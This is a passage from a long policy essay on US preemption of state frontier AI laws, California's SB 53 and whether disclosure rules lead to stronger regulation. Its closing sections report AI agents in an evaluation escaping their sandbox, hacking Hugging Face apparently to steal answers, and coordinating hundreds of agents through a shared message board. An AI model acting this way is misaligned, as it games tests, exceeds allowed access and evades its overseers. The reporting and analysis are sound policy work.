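In September, Reuters reported that senators were negotiating a stronger bill. Under the terms summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

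The negotiators were Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one.

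The power to block a release would be the largest federal duty offered so far, and it is close to what California's SB 1047 would have done in 2024. The account comes from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published a text, so it is unclear whether the bill would override only safety rules for frontier models or state AI laws in general.

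On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried a statement in which Trahan announced a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow. If the new text let states keep stronger laws, it would turn the federal rules from an upper limit into a minimum, and California could require faster incident reports or stricter audits than federal law does.

That change would also remove much of the benefit to developers. A company that supported the July bill to avoid a stricter California law would not have that reason to support the new one, and Republicans who wanted uniform rules would have less reason to vote for it.

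Trahan may need their votes less in future. From January 2027, Republicans will no longer control both chambers of Congress. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, including H.R. 9925, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. However, Trump can still veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats who want federal safety duties may still have to offer some preemption in return.

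### Did state laws provoke the preemption drive?

Congress came close to barring state frontier AI transparency laws before any were in force, so the dates do not support the simplest version of the claim that weak first laws invite a federal ceiling. The Senate voted down the moratorium in July 2025. That month, Carnegie Endowment (2025) still described California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Michigan proposal as bills. Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months after the vote.

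State regulation in general better explains the push for preemption. Colorado had passed a broad AI act in 2024, and SB 1047 had reached Newsom's desk the same year. Companies had good reason to expect more laws, and a threatened law can create demand for preemption before any state enacts it. The moratorium's wording fits this explanation because it covered all kinds of automated decisions. So does the December executive order, which used Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a harmful state law.

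State frontier safety laws became the main target of preemption only in 2026. The June draft would have displaced them along with some other rules on model development, and the FRONTIER Act focused on them. The proposed federal duties were also modeled on these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely followed the state laws' requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

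The reasons politicians gave also changed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government opposed state frontier rules because it was concerned about overregulation and its effects on AI development. The June draft still cited economic importance and international competition, but used them to argue for uniform federal oversight. In July, the case for the FRONTIER Act also drew on an accident. A statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents should not stay hidden.

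SB 53 therefore did not start the drive for preemption, and California would not have avoided it by not passing the law. The law may still have made a federal ceiling easier to pass. It gave Congress a tested set of mild duties that many developers were already carrying out, so a member who wanted preemption could offer those duties without adding much to the companies' obligations. The record best supports this version of the critics' argument, though such duties can also be a starting point for stricter ones, as they were in the June draft.

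### Has the federal offer grown?

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | Enforcement of most AI regulation for ten years, later five | Nothing |
| Late-2025 push | Enforcement of state AI laws | Nothing agreed |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any laws struck down in court; possibly some broadband money | Nothing, though an agency was to consider a disclosure standard |
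| White House framework, March 2026 | Nothing unless Congress acted | Nothing unless Congress acted |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on model development, for three years | Publish frameworks and model reports; report incidents; accept audits every six months, for three years; not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Meet federal minimum standards for frameworks; publish model reports; report incidents; accept yearly audits and, for the largest, continuing assessment; obey emergency orders |
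| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished | Meet a duty of care; obey orders blocking unsafe releases |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Unclear until the full text appears | Follow updated FRONTIER Act rules, with full text to come |

Sponsors of preemption now offer much more in return than they did in 2025, but the offer has not grown with every revision. Between June and July, they added minimum standards and emergency orders but dropped the whistleblower protections and the date on which states would recover their powers.

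The July bill also moved some companies into stricter categories and others into milder ones. A company with revenue of $600 million a year that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years would have faced a review of its precautions every six months under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would face only a yearly check that it was following its framework, because its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion is below the $5 billion threshold. A start-up with the same AI spending but revenue of $40 million a year would have had no framework duty under the June draft but would have one under the July bill.

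The moratorium's defeat is one plausible reason for the growth, since food companies too got preemption only after accepting a federal duty. New incidents and more capable models may also explain it, since they would have strengthened the case for federal rules even if nobody had wanted preemption. The proposals also came from different people, and Obernolte and Trahan's offer does not commit Cruz or the White House. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

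The June draft offered more in exchange for preemption, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it drew opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society. Some companies evidently preferred to keep fighting state laws, or to wait for a preemption bill with fewer concessions.

### The case for one standard, and the case against it

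Supporters of a single national standard want to spare developers from differing state rules. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would let smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The three state laws differ. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's $1 million, and Illinois also requires outside audits. But a developer can satisfy all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. For now, these differences mostly mean that companies have to meet the strictest rule on each subject. They would become a more serious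 problem if, for example, ten states each required a separate audit by a different method.

National reach is also a weaker argument for preempting state AI laws than it was for food labels. Most leading American AI developers are based in California, so SB 53 already makes them publish frameworks that anyone in the country can read.

The better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things the states can't easily do. It has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that understand the relevant dangers, and it can act against a model nationwide. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should reject it as written and pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

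Narrowing the preemption clause won over at least one critic. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Trahan said Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had helped improve the bill before endorsing it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also wrote favourably about the FRONTIER Act and singled out its emergency power as unique.

Opponents reply that a federal law can have these advantages without taking power from the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

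Steinhauser's test is useful but hard to apply because the protections differ in kind. The July bill would create a national emergency power that no state has. In return, states could no longer respond when a federal reporting rule proved too weak. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often Congress would correct its own mistakes, and its record on spam is not encouraging.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making preemption narrow and conditional. It also wants the government to check developers at first, because a private market in independent safety checks does not yet exist. The lack of such a market is also a problem for both House bills, whose timetables depend on finding qualified auditors within about a year. Congress could partly address this by leaving state laws in force until the Commerce Department had issued its framework rules and licensed enough auditors.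 Developers that wanted relief from state laws would then have a reason to help the federal system start on time.

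## Whether a first law uses up political will

Congress has not yet barred California from passing AI safety laws stronger than SB 53. But SB 53 could still become the upper limit if it satisfies the people who would otherwise have pushed for a stronger law.

Supporters might stop pushing for stronger rules because they believe the law has dealt with the danger. They might also lose interest for reasons unrelated to the law, as people do with most issues. The law would have made stronger rules less likely only in the first case.

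### Laws that mainly reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman developed the idea of reassurance in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) and the book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He distinguished an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols suggesting that a threat is under control. A regulatory law can satisfy the public's interest in symbols while giving it few of the benefits the law promised. Laws that reassure the public in this way but change little in the conduct they address are called symbolic legislation.

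Edelman describes organised groups as small, well informed and seeking specific benefits, while the general public is large, loosely organised and understands policy through simplified images. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib (2010), quotes Edelman's claim that the provisions that least affect who gets what receive the most publicity. Edelman's examples included antitrust law, utility regulation and banking controls. He argued that such laws calm the public and so let industries take more than they could have with no law. If that is right, a symbolic AI law would leave developers freer than they were before it passed.

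This theory doesn't easily explain why industries often fight laws that critics call symbolic. When Kling dismissed Elizabeth Warren's role in a new consumer finance agency as symbolic reassurance, a reader asked why financial firms were fighting her. The same question applies to SB 53. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed California's efforts to regulate AI. Executives at their companies also backed a $100 million political committee to fight regulation. But companies might oppose even an empty law if they expected a stronger one to follow, so their opposition doesn't show that SB 53 itself has much effect.

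### How much of SB 53 is symbolic

Four tests help separate a symbolic law from a merely modest one: whether it requires more than companies already do, whether the government pays to carry it out, whether someone can detect and punish violations, and whether the penalties are large enough to affect a company's decisions.

Several leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. According to The New Republic, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant with the state's requirements because it had signed the European Union's voluntary AI code. If California agreed, the law would add little to what OpenAI had already accepted.

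Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it makes voluntary promises enforceable. A developer that skips a test it promised to run now risks a penalty, whereas before it risked mainly embarrassment. This change is real but limited, because the developer can still rewrite the safety framework that contains its promises. The requirements for incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use go further, because they give the state information that companies could previously keep to themselves.

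SB 53 relies on the existing Office of Emergency Services rather than a dedicated board like the one proposed in SB 1047. If California funded staff there who understand AI, that would be evidence that it intends to use the reports the office receives.

Without mandatory audits, the attorney general will depend heavily on employees to reveal violations that a company has not reported, so the law's whistleblower protections are important. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

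For example, SB 53 protects a safety researcher who reports a skipped test, but it may not protect a product engineer who reports the same thing. California's general whistleblower law would still help the engineer if skipping the test was illegal, but probably not if the engineer reported a serious danger that broke no rule. The SB 53 provision fits Edelman's pattern because it is well publicised but covers fewer people than its description suggests, though "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection it gives those it does cover.

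The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about eleven minutes. It might gain far more by releasing a model a week early than it would lose in fines. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit could embarrass the company or reveal damaging documents, but the fine alone would seldom change its decision.

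SB 53 adds some real duties but gives the state weak means of enforcing them. It may not have reassured many people, since few Californians are likely to have followed a bill about AI safety frameworks. If it used up anyone's political will, it was probably that of legislators, donors and campaigners.

A law's symbolism can also encourage further action. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on SB 53, told The New Republic that it was the first American law to state clearly that catastrophic AI risk deserves serious attention. The sponsor of a later bill can cite the state's own finding that the danger is worth regulating, whereas sponsors in 2024 had to argue that point from the beginning.

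### When the public loses interest

Public interest in a problem can fade even without a law to reassure people. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that most important domestic issues in the United States go through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

1. A serious problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
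3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away benefits that many of them enjoy.
4. Some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject or get bored, and a newer issue attracts attention.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

This cycle makes it easy to blame a first law for a decline in public interest that it did not cause. Legislators have the most reason to act during the second stage, when voters want a quick solution. If interest then falls, critics may conclude that the law reassured people, although the cost of stronger regulation or a newer issue would have reduced interest even without the law.

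Downs expected the cycle mainly where a minority suffers from a problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject is no longer exciting. AI fits this description only partly. Developers and many users benefit from it, but a catastrophe could hurt almost anyone. New models also keep AI in the news, although the coverage is often about jobs or investment and may not increase support for rules on catastrophic risk.

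Even when public interest fades, policy doesn't necessarily return to where it started. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed the punctuated-equilibrium theory of policy, argue that a burst of attention leaves behind institutions that can shape policy for decades after the public has moved on. In this theory, long periods of small adjustments alternate with sudden large changes, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* stresses that the same political system produces both. A quiet year or two after a first law is therefore weak evidence that its effects are over.

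Downs partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that new agencies and programmes usually survive the loss of public interest, and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested that prediction with 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. It counted each time the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

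The average combines areas that differed widely. Welfare had about nine changes per decade before its peak in the 1960s and 25 afterwards. Transport also peaked in the 1960s but rose only from about 20 to 22, and the later period was longer because it ran to mid-1982. Housing, which was not among the five areas, peaked in the 1940s. It had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about 16 in each later decade.

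These figures also count abolishing an agency as activity, so more activity does not always mean stronger regulation. But they suggest that governments rarely stop working on a subject once they have organisations devoted to it. After a peak, most changes replaced existing organisations. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

According to Peters and Hogwood, people who want to replace an existing programme no longer have to establish that the subject is the government's business. The programme's officials and beneficiaries also have something to protect, and they can use their position to promote a change or resist it. SB 53 gives its supporters the first advantage but little help from officials or beneficiaries, because it created no agency whose main job is AI safety.

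### Experiments on weak and strong policies

Researchers can test reassurance more directly by randomly choosing who hears about a weak policy and then asking everyone about a strong one. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments of this kind in 2019. The strong policy was usually a carbon tax, and the weak one was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forcing them. Under the nudge, households would get a renewable energy plan by default but could opt out.

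In the first three experiments, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the other three, the researchers varied which policy participants considered first. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone or first | Nudge also offered, or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
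| Repeat with a new sample | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, but stressing what the tax would cost households | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, again stressing the cost | About 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions | About 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the policies varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied in a new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

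The energy nudge lowered support for the carbon tax every time, although the three drops of ten points or less were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The combined environmental results showed a fairly small effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply unwilling to support two policies at once. They seem to have treated the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax because both addressed the same problem.

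A similar effect appeared outside climate policy. Support for expanding Social Security fell from 59% to 41% when participants first considered a nudge to save for retirement. Among the public policy graduates, it fell from 64% to 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of these graduates had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so expertise does not obviously protect people from the effect.

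Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so the effect ran in only one direction. Critics of weak first laws fear this pattern, in which the weak measure reduces support for the strong one.

But in the final experiment, support for the tax was 72% among participants who learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, compared with 60% among those who considered the nudge first without that information. Telling participants that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes had almost the same effect. Neither message made the nudge less popular. Sponsors of a weak AI law could therefore reduce the risk that it becomes the upper limit on regulation by admitting how little it does, though a governor who has just signed a law has a reason to make it sound more effective.

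These results may exaggerate the risk that a first AI law uses up political will. A carbon tax raises household bills, so voters have a reason to prefer an easier alternative. An AI audit would mostly cost developers, and voters might never notice the expense. The participants also made hypothetical choices in a survey, while campaigners and legislators spend months learning what a bill does.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a closer parallel, in which companies restrain themselves to avoid stricter rules. They ran experiments to test how voters, government officials and environmental activists (recruited with help from the conservation group Audubon) responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest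 when every company in an industry took part.

The result for activists and officials matters most for AI because these groups follow regulation more closely than most voters do. It suggests that voluntary safety frameworks may have weakened demand for AI regulation before SB 53. SB 53 might strengthen that effect by requiring a framework from every large developer, since critics can no longer point to an obvious laggard as evidence that voluntary promises are inadequate. However, people may respond differently to a legal duty than to a promise, particularly if the state catches a company breaking the law.

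The public does not always lose when support for a stricter law falls. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange than public regulation, but that its benefits may be smaller and companies must actually change their conduct. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether AI safety frameworks lead to such changes, because the most important tests take place inside the companies.

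### Has SB 53 exhausted anyone?

The two audit laws and Newsom's September order came in 2026, within a year of SB 53. This is good evidence that SB 53 did not quickly use up California politicians' will to regulate AI safety. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 did not reduce that will at all, because without the law legislators might have demanded more, such as compulsory audits.

Interest also continued outside California. New York and Illinois passed their own laws, and by the end of 2025 legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar ones, according to The New Republic. Julia Powles, who directs a technology law institute at UCLA, told the magazine that policymakers feel they missed their chance to regulate social media and do not want to repeat the mistake with AI. SB 53 does not remove that reason to act.

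A national count of AI bills before and after September 2025 would be a poor test of whether a first law uses up political will. Most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and legislators in states without a safety law have not passed one that they might consider sufficient. Comparing frontier safety bills in states with and without such a law would be more useful, although the states that acted first were probably more concerned to begin with. Polls taken before and after a law have a similar weakness, because a new model or an accident can also change opinion. A better survey would tell a random half of its participants about SB 53 and then ask everyone whether they supported mandatory audits.

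The federal government's actions in 2026 show how quickly an event can change official priorities. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large improvement in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

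In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

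Six months earlier, the same administration had ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It changed its approach soon after Mythos Preview, plausibly because of a leap in hacking ability, although the timing alone does not prove this. State transparency laws had evidently not convinced federal officials that the danger was under control.

This is still an imperfect test of whether a first law uses up political will, because Congress had passed no frontier safety law that could have made federal politicians complacent. The Commerce Department also used existing powers, which required neither a vote in Congress nor public pressure. The episode shows that officials can become alarmed again, but it is weaker evidence about whether legislators would pass a permanent rule.

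California's quick response to the OpenAI hack is a closer test, because the state already had a safety law that could have made it complacent.

However, an event can restore attention only after a danger has become visible. Calvin told The New Republic that some companies are trying to grow so quickly that they will be too entrenched for meaningful oversight by the time the public demands it. If he is right, a first law that reduces pressure for even two or three years could do lasting damage to the chances of a stronger one.

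## Whether mandatory disclosure produces the evidence for stronger rules

Supporters of transparency laws hope that company reports will reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Newsom's working group, made this argument. It called for companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and for a system for reporting harm caused by AI, partly so that officials could find gaps in their own powers. SB 53 follows much of this plan, and if the plan works, the law will produce evidence for stronger rules.

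### From a report to a rule

Five things have to happen, in order.

1. *Companies file reports.* They won't if the law's definitions leave out the events that matter, or if companies avoid looking for problems they would have to report.
2. *The reports are true and comparable.* They won't be if companies guess, or if each one chooses its own measure.
3. *Someone with power reads them.* This fails if the reports go to an office with nobody qualified to read them, or if secrecy keeps them from legislators, investors and journalists.
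4. *They reveal a problem.* They may not if the law measures the wrong thing.
5. *A stronger rule follows.* It may not if the industry blocks it, or if officials decide that publication is enough.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A disclosure law can therefore fail to produce a stronger rule even if no part of it is badly designed.

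Disclosure can also lead companies to change what they do without any new rule, because they would rather not publish an embarrassing number. These changes may make a later rule easier to adopt, or make it seem unnecessary.

### Factory pollution

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following August, a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required manufacturing plants to report each year how many pounds of about 300 listed chemicals they released into the air, water and land. The EPA published the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

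Some companies reacted before anyone had seen the data. Just before the first reports were due in 1988, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA released the first figures. That is a small loss for a large company, but it suggests that investors had learned something new.

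Reported releases fell by almost half over the next decade, though some of the reduction may not have been real, because plants could estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions that plants had reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an odd distribution of first digits, which can be a sign that numbers were invented or reported carelessly.

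Even with these flaws, the inventory contributed to a much stronger law. The EPA had been able to regulate hazardous air pollutants one at a time since 1970, but by 1990 it had set standards for only seven. The inventory showed that factories were releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress itself listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to base emission limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved.

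A total in pounds is a poor measure of danger, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. But members of Congress had been trying for years to tighten the rules on toxic air pollution, and the total gave them a number that anyone could understand. The inventory helped the 1990 law pass, but so did concern about acid rain and a new president who had campaigned on the environment.

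### Trans fat

By the early 1990s, researchers had linked trans fat to heart disease. Most trans fat came from partially hydrogenated oils. From January 2006, the FDA required companies to list trans fat on packaged food labels, but a company could print zero if a serving contained less than half a gram. Someone who ate four servings with 0.4 grams each would consume 1.6 grams from food labeled as containing none.

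Many companies changed their recipes so that they could list zero grams of trans fat on their labels. The FDA later estimated that average trans fat consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, although lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans also contributed.

The federal trans fat label did not cover restaurants. In 2005 New York City asked restaurants to stop using trans fat voluntarily, but about half still used it after the campaign, roughly the same share as before. The city's Board of Health restricted it in December 2006, and by November 2008 fewer than 2% of restaurants still used it. Federal law prevented the city from creating its own nutrition label, but not from banning an ingredient. The federal label made the ban easier to carry out, because inspectors could check the labels on packages in restaurant kitchens and suppliers were already developing substitutes.

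In June 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognised as safe" and gave manufacturers three years to stop using them. It acted partly under pressure from Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat for decades. He petitioned for a ban in 2009 and sued the agency in 2013 for not replying.

Medical research had already established that trans fat was harmful, so the labels added little evidence of danger. But they led companies to show that they could replace trans fat at an acceptable cost, which weakened the main objection to a ban. AI safety frameworks could have a similar effect. If most large developers publish that they already use outside evaluators before release, it becomes harder to argue that a law requiring this would be ruinous.

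Most of the trans fat was gone by 2013, and the label's success could have led the FDA to leave the rest to shoppers. The agency moved to remove it anyway, partly because federal health officials estimated that doing so could prevent up to 7,000 deaths a year.

### Mortgage lending

In the early 1970s, community groups in Chicago and other cities accused banks of taking deposits from poor and Black neighbourhoods while refusing to lend there. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required banks to publish how much they lent in each part of a metropolitan area, but did not require them to lend more anywhere.

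Two years later, Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act, which told regulators to assess whether each bank met the credit needs of its whole community. Regulators had to consider a bank's record when it wanted to merge or expand, and community groups could use the mortgage figures to oppose a merger.

The early figures on bank lending left out rejected applications and applicants' race. In 1988 Bill Dedman, a reporter at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, combined the figures with other records and found that local banks lent about five times as often in white neighbourhoods as in Black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. The next year Congress required lenders to report the race, sex and income of each applicant and whether the application succeeded.

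The new data showed that lenders rejected Black applicants more than twice as often as white ones. Lenders correctly replied that the data left out credit histories. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected the missing information from local lenders. The gap in rejection rates between minority and white applicants was 18 percentage points, and adjusting for differences such as credit history reduced it to about 8. Some economists disputed the study's data and methods, but the result made it harder to attribute the whole gap to credit.

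Dedman's articles also led the Justice Department to investigate Decatur Federal, an Atlanta lender. In 1992, 17 years after the disclosure act, Decatur agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants. From 2004 lenders also had to report the price of their more expensive loans, and in 2011 Countrywide agreed to pay $335 million over claims that it had charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more or steered them into worse loans.

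This case fits the argument best of the three, because each set of figures exposed a gap that Congress or regulators then filled. But the public figures never proved discrimination by themselves. They helped investigators choose which lenders to examine, and investigators then needed the legal power to open the loan files.

### How often disclosure works

These cases are well known because disclosure had an effect, so they make it look more reliable than it is. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found mixed results. Disclosure worked best when people got the information at the moment they needed it and in a form they could use. Diners in Los Angeles, for example, see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window before they go in.

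Fung, Graham and Weil found that many disclosure laws start as weak compromises and tend to improve only if groups that use the information can defend the laws or companies benefit from better reporting. The Toxics Release Inventory had such defenders. In December 2006 the EPA let more plants file a short form without quantities, and in 2009 Congress reversed the change.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that mandated disclosure mostly fails because it requires too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to explain it clearly, and ordinary people have to read and understand it along with hundreds of other disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that legislators like disclosure because it is cheap and hard to oppose, and so adopt it in place of rules that would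 work better.

The first criticism is not a serious problem for SB 53, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about patients, borrowers and shoppers, while the readers of an AI safety framework are mostly researchers, journalists, officials and rival companies. The criticism about substitution is harder to dismiss. California's legislators kept the duty to publish and gave up the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but only after a veto showed that they could not have both.

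### What the published frameworks have revealed

Developers of frontier AI have no common unit for reporting, whereas factories reported pounds, food companies reported grams, and banks reported loans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the developers' disclosures.

Suppose company A classifies a model as high-risk if it can help a novice break into a computer, while company B does so only if the model can carry out the whole attack alone. A model that can only help a novice would be high-risk at A but not at B. The number of models each company classifies as high-risk would therefore depend more on its definition than on what its models can do.

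Outsiders can still compare a company's promises with its earlier ones. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. This finding supports the argument that companies should not write their own rules. But several of these companies published frameworks before SB 53, so the evidence is not entirely a result of the law.

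Outsiders can also compare a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for such a model, including against deception and sabotage, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

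OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to check. But the company that wrote the rule was also the first to interpret it, after its model had crossed the threshold. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or official has since publicly found a violation of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

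A later case shows a framework affecting what a company did. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer releases it, so OpenAI probably disclosed the danger voluntarily.

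### What the incident reports have revealed

The first serious test of incident reporting was a hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. During an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, the models escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over about four days.

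At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said that OpenAI's incident had not met the law's threshold, and that the state had learned of it, and of similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, from voluntary disclosures. He did not say whether the office had received reports about anything else. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what SB 53 would produce.

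The New York and Illinois laws would not have done better. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. The hack could qualify only under the category for deceptive models, which requires a material increase in catastrophic risk and excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

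The law may not exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it expressly does. Arnold and Llerena note that the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Under this definition, a company must report an incident only if the incident shows a higher catastrophic risk, but officials may need the report to judge whether it does. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even if nobody has been hurt.

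A report under the current laws would also contain little more than the date and a short summary. It would probably not explain how hard the isolated environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, or whether OpenAI had seen warning signs. Without those details, an official could not tell whether the incident showed a dangerous new ability or a badly secured test.

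Voluntary disclosure answered some of these questions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in late August, after OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

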